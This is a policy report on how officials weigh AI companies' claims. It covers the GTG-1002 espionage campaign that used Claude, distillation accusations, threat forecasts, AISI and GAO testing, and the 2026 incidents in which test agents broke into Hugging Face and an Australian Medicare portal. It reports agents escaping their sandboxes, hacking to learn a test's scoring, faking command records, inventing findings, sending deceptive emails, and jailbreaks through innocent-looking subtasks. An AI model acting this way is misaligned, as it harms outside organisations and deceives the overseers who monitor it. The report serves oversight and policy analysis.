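Congress's best-known example of an AI-run attack came from Anthropic. In November 2025, seven months before the directive, the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that they were security staff doing authorised tests. They broke their plan into small tasks that each looked innocent, and connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic said that a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and that Claude carried out 80–90% of the work while people stepped in at four to six important decisions per campaign.

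Anthropic could observe the requests, the answers and the accounts. It inferred from these that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, and expressed high confidence in this without publishing the evidence. Chinese officials rejected the accusation. The 80–90% figure is also an interpretation, because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. An ordinary scanner can send thousands of probes after one human command, and by a simple count it would have done over 99% of the work.

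Critics including Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are details such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Without them, outside researchers couldn't connect the campaign to a known group or find further victims. Others doubted that attackers could get so much reliable work out of a model that often frustrated honest users. Anthropic told the authorities and the affected organisations about the campaign, so both had some means of checking its account, but neither published a full account of their own.

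The report also contained details that a pure advertisement would have left out. Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The episode was embarrassing for Anthropic, since a customer had used its product to spy on people. But the report also presented Claude as capable of running most of an espionage operation, and Anthropic advised defenders to use AI more.

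The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. An aide who copied the first version into a briefing note would have overstated the speed of the attack by a factor of several hundred.

Senator Chris Murphy quickly posted that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted rules that would eliminate open models. Neither had seen the logs. LeCun also had an interest in the answer, because he worked for a company that released open models.

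The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify, and Logan Graham of Anthropic appeared in December. When the chairman, Andrew Garbarino, announced the request, he stated as fact what the company had reported with high confidence, that a foreign adversary had used a commercial model for nearly an entire operation. Even so, the committee used the hearing to question the only witness in public, which officials can do without technical staff.

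Later events have made the central claim more plausible. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to attack it. The test results and the break-in leave little doubt that models can carry out long attacks with little human help. They don't confirm that the weaker Claude of autumn 2025 did 80–90% of the work, or that China was responsible. But an official who dismissed the report as marketing would have missed a useful early warning.

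### Copied models

American companies also accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The companies object when a competitor distils theirs through false accounts and against their terms of use.

OpenAI told reporters in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, and repeated the accusation in a memo to the House committee on China in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

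| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 21% |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% |

DeepSeek was the most famous of the three, but it accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic's figures are therefore weak evidence that copying Claude explains DeepSeek's success. However, a few well-chosen answers can be more useful than many ordinary ones, and the figures don't cover anything DeepSeek may have taken from other companies.

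Anthropic had observed the accounts, the questions and their timing. It linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. The volume and pattern of the questions make it reasonable to infer that the companies then trained models on the answers. Concluding that the answers account for much of the companies' progress goes further beyond the evidence. To test that conclusion, somebody would need the companies' training data or would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers.

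DeepSeek has given an explanation for the resemblance in style, but not for thousands of false accounts. In a 2025 paper in Nature, its researchers said that the web pages used to train V3 contained text written by OpenAI's models, but that they had not set out to include it. A model can therefore pick up ChatGPT's phrases even if no one meant to copy ChatGPT, so an official shouldn't treat a similar style as proof of deliberate copying.

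The accusers have a commercial interest, since they compete with these Chinese models and lose sales to cheaper copies. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. It reasoned that apparently independent Chinese progress may depend on American models, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The argument is coherent, but the same evidence could also weaken the case for controls. If a rival can get much of a model's ability by asking it questions, restricting chips may protect less than officials hope.

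In April 2026 the White House adopted the accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the government had information about industrial-scale copying campaigns, mainly from China, that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised that agencies would share information with American companies, help them develop defences and look at ways to hold the copiers to account. He also wrote that copied models do not match the full performance of the originals but can seem comparable on selected benchmarks.

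The memo did not describe the evidence behind the statement. The government may have had its own intelligence, or it may have relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic had told it. If it relied on the companies, the memo could rest on the same logs as their reports and would not be independent confirmation of them. A legislator can ask whether any of the information came from outside the companies, a question the White House could answer without revealing a secret source.

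### A race with little evidence on one side

Officials can also recommend a major policy with hardly any company evidence to examine. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

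The recommendation assumes that China is racing for AGI too, or soon will be. The commission could observe heavy Chinese spending on AI, the government's public plan to lead the world by 2030 and a growing number of capable models. But a country may do all this without a crash programme to build AGI, because it may want AI mainly for its factories, hospitals and army. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the commission for offering little evidence of such a race. Altman also gave no proof for his 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project.

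One of the commissioners who promoted the idea, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. He may still be right, and a secret Chinese programme would leave little public evidence. But intelligence agencies could look for one, and the commission could have asked for their findings before recommending a race. A race is also hard to stop if the evidence turns out to be poor, because China could respond to an American crash programme by starting its own.

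Congress has not created the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to speed up scientific research using the national laboratories' data and computers, a more modest goal than AGI.

### Official forecasts and later events

Intelligence agencies are supposed to combine company reports with their own information. The public version of the US Annual Threat Assessment, which covers the main dangers to the country, cites no sources, so readers can't tell how the agencies did this. The March 2026 edition mentions an extortion operation in August 2025 in which someone used an AI tool against government, healthcare and emergency services, and religious institutions. Also in August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations of the same kinds. The match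 suggests that the agencies' example came from Anthropic, though they may have confirmed it independently.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more open about its methods. Its May 2025 assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027 draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public material, but doesn't link each judgement to a source. The centre expected AI to make intrusions more effective and more frequent, and to shorten the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers use it. It also judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely" before 2027, which means a probability of roughly 25–35% on the scale British intelligence analysts use.

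The forecast that skilled people would have to stay involved fitted GTG-1002 quite well six months later, since the attackers still made the main decisions. It looks worse after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Escaped test agents are arguably not the hostile hackers the centre had in mind, but the attack came close to what the centre had thought unlikely, and it happened before 2027. One event doesn't make the forecast a bad one, because things with a 30% probability should happen about three times in ten. Still, it would be a mistake to keep quoting it as reassurance.

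Official warnings had already become more urgent. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned, according to Defense One, that frontier models could sharply change cyber threats within months, not years, by helping both attackers and defenders move faster.

Faster work to defend computer systems seems to have caused disruption in November 2026. Within about a week, flights were grounded in the United States, Microsoft had failures, banks had problems, and the NSA's classified network had intermittent outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that these were separate incidents related to maintenance, "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". He added that organisations were repairing and upgrading their systems at an increasing rate, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

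Clayton had linked the NSA's outage to repairs to PHP, software that runs many websites, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports the same link in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. Two unnamed people said that most of the wider outages seemed to come from rushed efforts to repair flaws with AI, but it is unclear whether AI had found the flaw in PHP. The explanation also doesn't cover every case, since aviation officials had traced one nationwide halt to newly installed routers.

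Senator Chuck Schumer thought the timing was too much of a coincidence. He asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. Such a team could examine the logs of the NSA and other agencies directly, but it would again need the companies' records to investigate the failures at Microsoft and the banks.

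## How briefings shape views of loss-of-control risk

Threat assessments usually start with an attacker, such as a criminal or a foreign state, but there may be no attacker when operators lose control of their own AI system. Until the summer of 2026, officials had heard about this risk mostly through warnings and laboratory experiments. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Later reports and government documents let us work out roughly what the companies knew at each stage and when they told governments.

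### What the companies knew and when governments heard

OpenAI's hacking tests in July were supposed to keep the models off the internet. But agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on their own, got online and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. More than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports these figures, which come from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

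Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The company had reported it to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates OpenAI's own security alert to 19 July. OpenAI staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

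Also in June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Anthropic's models had been breaking into outside systems since April, because a set-up error left them connected to the internet during hacking exercises. Hamit (2026) gives the dates in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

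| Event | When the company noticed | When a government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | 19–20 July, after missed signs in late May and on 27 June | By 23 July; exact date unknown | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
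| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems, from April | 23–24 July | Unknown; Anthropic told the organisations it could reach on 27 July | 30 July |

The date in the first row is uncertain. According to CNA's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers push kill switch*, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing, but did not say when.

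The Australian government waited 83 days, from 19 June (18 June in US time) to 10 September, to be told about the Medicare breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not found the breach. At least 29 more passed between OpenAI recording it internally and emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. A law requiring companies to report what they know could have shortened only the second period.

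The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff saw it about 36 hours later. Australia's signals intelligence agency learned of it on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did on 19 September. The government therefore took nine days to tell some of the people most likely to have to act on it.

Victims often didn't know about the breaches either. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At the end of July, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, had said he suspected that leading companies had further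 incidents they had missed or kept quiet, according to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026). He was right about OpenAI, which by the time of the hearing had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Why the risk is easy to underrate

When Anthropic showed Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee, its staff set the task and the model carried it out. At NCITE's session in April, members asked questions and the models answered. In both cases a person was using a tool, so the obvious danger was that someone with bad intentions might misuse it.

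A company would also struggle to show officials a real loss of control, even if it wanted to. Anthropic found its three incidents in six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An official who watched ten of those runs, picked at random, would have had about a 0.04% chance of seeing one of the six. She would have needed to watch about 16,000 for an even chance. A presenter can't rehearse behavior that nobody expects from the model, the way they could rehearse a hack until it works.

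That low rate is a poor guide to how models behave when they have the opportunity, because most of the runs may have had no route to the internet. About 58% of the OpenAI agents that used the message board later joined the attack, but they influenced one another, so they don't count as 1,200 independent trials.

Researchers can stage such behaviour in an experiment. García Martínez recommends a video of under two minutes in which Apollo Research explains its tests for scheming, which roughly means a model secretly pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. She finds that concrete examples help lawmakers grasp the risk, but only partly. An official can still object that the researchers built the situation and then found the behaviour they were looking for, though that objection is much harder to make about the Medicare portal.

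Misuse is also easier to understand than loss of control because it has a culprit, and governments already have police and intelligence agencies to deal with culprits. Hugging Face called law enforcement and later learned that the intrusion came from someone else's test. Its chief executive then said he believed there was "no malicious intent".

Some of the people García Martínez briefed assumed that a system had to be conscious or evil to scheme. García Martínez later reported that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed models to deceive people or resist being shut down. Both groups expected harmful behavior to come from somebody who meant harm, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

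But officials can worry about AI without having a human enemy in mind. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) records two such worries from a House roundtable in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's disclosure. Representative Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", and Representative John McGuire feared that a model might stop the American military from using lethal force because it judged this immoral. These members were already uneasy, but they lacked a specific case to examine, which the companies could provide.

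This third obstacle, that the evidence is inside the companies, is the best supported. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Kwon and Casper had warned that regulators could not see internal systems of this kind. Even inside OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board. An OpenAI executive who briefed Congress that week could have said in good faith that the company's tests were safely contained.

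The company's records aren't perfect evidence either. METR found that agents had sometimes made it look as if they had run different commands. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful fakes, though METR described the faking it found as small in scale.

#### Whether the board would stop it

One British parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company's AI system posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it. That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking people who believe this whether boards always work perfectly, and says most of them quickly admit they don't. She doesn't say how many lawmakers share the belief, so it may be rare.

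The 2026 incidents partly support this view. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it locked away the prototype and delayed its most advanced training runs, and a safety committee of its board oversaw the review. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, a day before it had identified all three incidents. Both companies lost time in a race with rivals by stopping or delaying this work.

But a board can act only on the information it receives, and in this case the warnings had not even reached the managers in charge of the response. A board may also be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. An official who relies on the board should know how that dispute ended, even though it was not about stopping a particular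 model.

### A security problem or a loss of control

OpenAI's first announcement described the attack on Hugging Face as "an unprecedented cyber incident", offered the findings to help defenders, and said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test (OpenAI 2026). Five weeks later the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could take dangerous actions "that no human directed". MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had acknowledged that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue. The company said it had since understood that the models had used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning they had done things their developers did not intend.

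The first description of an incident affects who hears about it and what they ask. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. The agency's security staff confirmed the flaw and rated the incident low impact. A submission for the minister, Katy Gallagher, repeated the rating and said the breach had no regulatory implications. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a member of Gallagher's staff raised it, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised".

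The rating was a fair measure of the damage, since the portal held statistics. But to understand control, an official would also need to know what OpenAI had asked the agent to do, why it did something else, and why nobody noticed for weeks, none of which the rating covers. If a driverless lorry left the motorway and stopped in an empty field, the damage would be low too, but the transport minister would still want to know why it left the road.

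Kwon later said that OpenAI's staff had contacted technical people because they thought of the breach as "a technical situation", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is plausible, and Australian officials made much the same assumption. The officials also had their own reasons for keeping quiet. On 18 September the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent.

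Whether the three cases in the table count as loss of control depends on the definition. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives that July defines it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, and this arguably covers all three. None of them meets the narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because the companies could stop their models once they noticed.

Anthropic's case is the most debatable. It had told its models that they were in a simulation and, wrongly, that they had no internet access. Because of that error, it sees the incidents mainly as an "operational failure". It says none of the models tried to escape. But one model concluded that a target was probably real and carried on, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. A company and a critic could truthfully give a committee opposite answers about whether the company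 has ever lost control of a model.

### How lawmakers responded

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, restrict or shut off a dangerous model. The bill would generally apply to systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, according to Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A company that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day.

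The order would have done little in July. Nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the attack began, and by then Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert without being ordered to. The bill's other provisions, which require companies to report some incidents and keep records of them, are better suited to what happened. The revenue threshold could also exempt a company that had built a very capable model but not yet sold anything, even though the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that was not for sale.

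Other members tried to find out what had happened. In a letter of 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked OpenAI to publish its logs and a timeline, and insisted that these were "no ordinary cybersecurity incidents". OpenAI's reply, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), pointed to its conference talk, its blog post and the outside assessment, all of which were publicly available.

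Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September. He sent Altman 16 questions about matters including the test environment, the earlier warnings and the limits on outside auditors, with answers due by 1 October. His most serious charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The outside assessment could not settle this, because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report supports part of the charge, since some employees knew of misbehaviour in May and June and the tests continued. It is still unclear whether anyone with the authority to stop the tests understood what was happening.

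On the same day, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) published a letter accusing OpenAI of disclosing too little about how far its agents had gone. State prosecutors may learn more than either senator, because they can demand documents. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and 15 states had already told it to preserve its records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

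In Australia, OpenAI had to answer questions in public. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that Kwon began his evidence in Sydney on 6 October with an apology, and that Altman had declined to appear. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had delayed to understand the facts first, and that it would now notify people even with partial information. He said the company had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours because new monitoring raises an alarm during tests. If that is right, OpenAI could have avoided much of the 83-day delay by making different choices.

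#### Official statements before and after

Some governments had named loss of control as a risk well before 2026. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Kwon and Casper note that California's SB 53, signed that September, covers "loss of human control". A federal bill introduced the day SB 53 was signed would have officials test models for "loss-of-control scenarios".

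Branch (2026) argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that policymakers had nevertheless often treated such capabilities as a future problem. After July, policymakers spoke of them as a present problem, but many of those who reacted most strongly already held that view. Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored that federal bill. Senator Mark Warner said the incident was "precisely why" the government should test models, which he had already proposed before OpenAI's announcement.

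By September, Senator Ted Cruz, who had long argued for light regulation, was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, which is a better sign of changed minds. But sources close to the talks said the main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his warning about human extinction (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). His warning seems to have moved these senators more than a documented break-in did. However, the two came within weeks of each other, and the break-in may have made the warning more persuasive.

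### Briefings that raise concern

Companies sometimes acknowledge the risk rather than play it down. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Altman said in an interview with Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that progress on safety would probably set the pace from then on. He also said that "It has all gone quite well so far" and that people should not project all sorts of things onto the Hugging Face attack. An official could find the interview either alarming or reassuring.

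The warnings also come with some costly actions, such as OpenAI's delayed training runs. On 9 September, the day of the two senators' letters, the company called for mandatory national safety rules and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July asking the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing development. Some of this may be marketing, but officials who listened to the companies in 2026 heard plenty about danger. They heard much less about specific failures until the companies had investigated them, and general warnings about future models can't replace information about specific incidents, such as an agent leaving its test environment in May.

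#### ControlAI's results

ControlAI has the best figures on whether a briefing can raise concern. García Martínez reports that one in three lawmakers she had met by May 2025 publicly supported the group's campaign when asked. Staffers and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

She attributes much of this to the way she introduces the subject. If she just said that AI could cause human extinction, lawmakers would expect her to prove it. Instead she shows them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets them read the signatories' names, which include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Her campaign therefore relies partly on the signatures of chief executives whose plans it opposes to persuade lawmakers.

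A signature is a firmer result than polite praise after a meeting, but it doesn't show how likely a lawmaker thinks extinction is. The campaign text begins with what scientists and executives have said, which a lawmaker can endorse without having a view on that likelihood. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation, and some may have signed mainly for the regulation. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have signed after reading an email. Lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who didn't.

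By February 2026 the campaign had more than 100 supporters in the UK's parliaments, and García Martínez had briefed 126 parliamentarians in person. Some supporters had joined without a briefing, so these figures don't give a success rate for the briefings. She says growth sped up after the first 40 or 50 supporters, as members introduced colleagues and constituents wrote to their MPs. A lawmaker who signs because a trusted colleague has done so may be acting sensibly, but their signature adds little evidence about the risk.

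Concern doesn't always lead to action. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation to ask what they could do about the risk. Others were defeatist, and asked how anyone could manage powerful AI when governments hadn't managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. Although these lawmakers didn't underrate the risk, they might vote the same way as someone who did.

### Whether the risk is overstated

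At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." A sceptic could accept every fact about the 2026 incidents and still agree with him, because nothing in them resembles a machine that humanity can't switch off. OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately reduced or removed their models' safeguards. In the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's exercises, they had also given the models hacking tasks. People had made ordinary mistakes with the test environments. The known damage was limited, and the companies stopped the models once they noticed.

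The Medicare case is the best evidence against part of that argument, because the agent had been asked to research medical spending, not to hack anything. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it broke into the portal. A company that restricted only its hacking tests would have missed this break-in.

A set-up error does not fully explain the behaviour. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which may have taught them to do so. At Hugging Face, one agent described its actions as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. Better security in the test environment would help, but the next model might have learned the same behaviour.

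Scientists outside the companies make the larger claim that much more capable systems could permanently escape human control. Senator Bernie Sanders invited Hinton to a closed briefing for lawmakers in September, along with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. Cotra had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and could tell members what the agents had done. The incidents make the first steps of Hinton's argument more plausible, since models did evade controls and conceal some of their actions without being told to. They can't show whether a future system could keep that up against people trying to stop it. Atkinson himself wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

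The complaint that such risks distract from present harms is also partly fair, since legislators have little time for AI. Members at the April roundtable also raised pornographic deepfakes, federal workers' use of chatbots with sensitive data, and AI's energy use. Deepfakes have hurt more people so far than runaway agents have, although the agents have now created real work for Hugging Face and Services Australia too.

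But interest in one problem can also lead to interest in the other. García Martínez says that the spread of sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt whether existing law was adequate and to look more deeply into AI. If she is right, a present harm drew these members to her subject. She has a stake in that interpretation, however. Nobody seems to have measured whether those members then spent less time on deepfakes.

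## Ways to check what companies say

Australian officials learned from an OpenAI email that one of the company's agents had broken into the Medicare portal. Governments don't always have to wait for a company to volunteer such information. They can test models, require developers to report, support evaluators who work inside companies, and protect employees who speak up. These checks correct different errors, but they all depend on the company to some degree.

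### Britain's tests of Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview around the time Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Anthropic supplied the model, but AISI chose the tasks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

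Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed it before. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI reported Mythos's failures as well as its successes and ran other models on the same task, so an official can see roughly how reliable Mythos was and how much of its ability was new. An official can't tell either of these things from the public accounts of Anthropic's demonstration to the House committee. AISI's success rate is only a rough estimate, though, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

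The results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a clear improvement, but the test had limits. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network at the start. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks. It had not tested well-defended networks and said it couldn't be sure about them, though a minister worried about a major bank would most want to know about those.

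Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test provided little evidence about Mythos's ability to attack industrial equipment. Without that explanation, an official could easily have taken the failure as reassurance about power stations.

#### Which version the evaluator gets

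AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos, a version saved later in its development. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests used an early internal version of Mythos, while the organisations that received the model in April got a much stronger one. An official who relied on AISI's first results therefore underestimated the model those organisations were using. The mix-up also helps explain why some people thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, since it completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early version of Mythos.

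AISI can choose the tasks, but the company decides which version of the model to hand over and when. An official who reads the results of an independent test should check that the evaluator tested the version customers can use.

Evaluators can also run out of hard enough tasks. By May, Mythos was solving the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter hacking exercises every time, even with a tight limit on computing, so AISI could no longer use them to measure how much better the next model was. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which would also help answer the question about well-defended systems.

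Independent tests can also do harm. In July, during AISI's evaluations, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and it is building better monitoring. AISI disclosed its mistake, but independent evaluators clearly need some supervision too.

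### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has compared Chinese companies' claims with its own results. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 model on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The two sets of results differ partly because CAISI's tests included benchmarks that are not public. A developer can't tune a model for questions it has never seen, and the answers are less likely to leak into the training data. The difference matters for policy because an official who thinks China is two months behind may give up on export controls that she would keep if she thought it was eight months behind.

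Outsiders can't check whether secret questions are fair. CAISI also has an interest in the results, because it belongs to a government that is competing with China. But it has published results that favour Chinese companies. It found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. In a later report, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) at its release. It rated the model's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

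Evaluators have more freedom with open-weight models than with closed ones. They can run the model on their own computers for as long as they like, and the company can't swap the version or cut off access. The leading American models are mostly closed, and government evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test them before release.

### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) got four released chatbots to help plan attacks. It didn't tell the companies about the test or ask for their cooperation, so they couldn't prepare. GAO therefore saw how the safeguards worked against a customer trying to get around them, which may differ from how a company describes them in a briefing.

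One of the companies gave GAO a more flattering summary of the same test. It said a third of the more than 300 prompts had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third safer alternatives, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. This summary is compatible with GAO's finding, because safeguards can work on most prompts and still fail on the few an attacker needs. A legislator who hears that a model refuses most dangerous requests should ask what happened when someone kept trying.

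GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) labels the four chatbots A to D and doesn't reveal which gave which answers, so an agency that uses one of them can't learn how it did. GAO also withheld the prompts and the methods that got around the safeguards. This was sensible because publishing them would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't repeat the test.

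The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one plan suggested a date with no event, and that some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO consulted experts and visited sites to check the plans, but it did not test every instruction.

Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped. GAO agreed that a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. However, CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes GAO as writing that plans which "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. Without a comparison, that claim about speed is only the investigators' judgement. GAO also acknowledged that the details were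 not new and that many were available online.

GAO published its findings on 18 November, more than five months after the tests. All four companies said they had improved their products since then. OpenAI reviewed 325 of the responses and gave the same requests to its newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers, but GAO did not verify this. Officials who want to know whether the November products are safer than the spring ones must therefore again rely on the companies' claims.

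### Who controls the American evaluators

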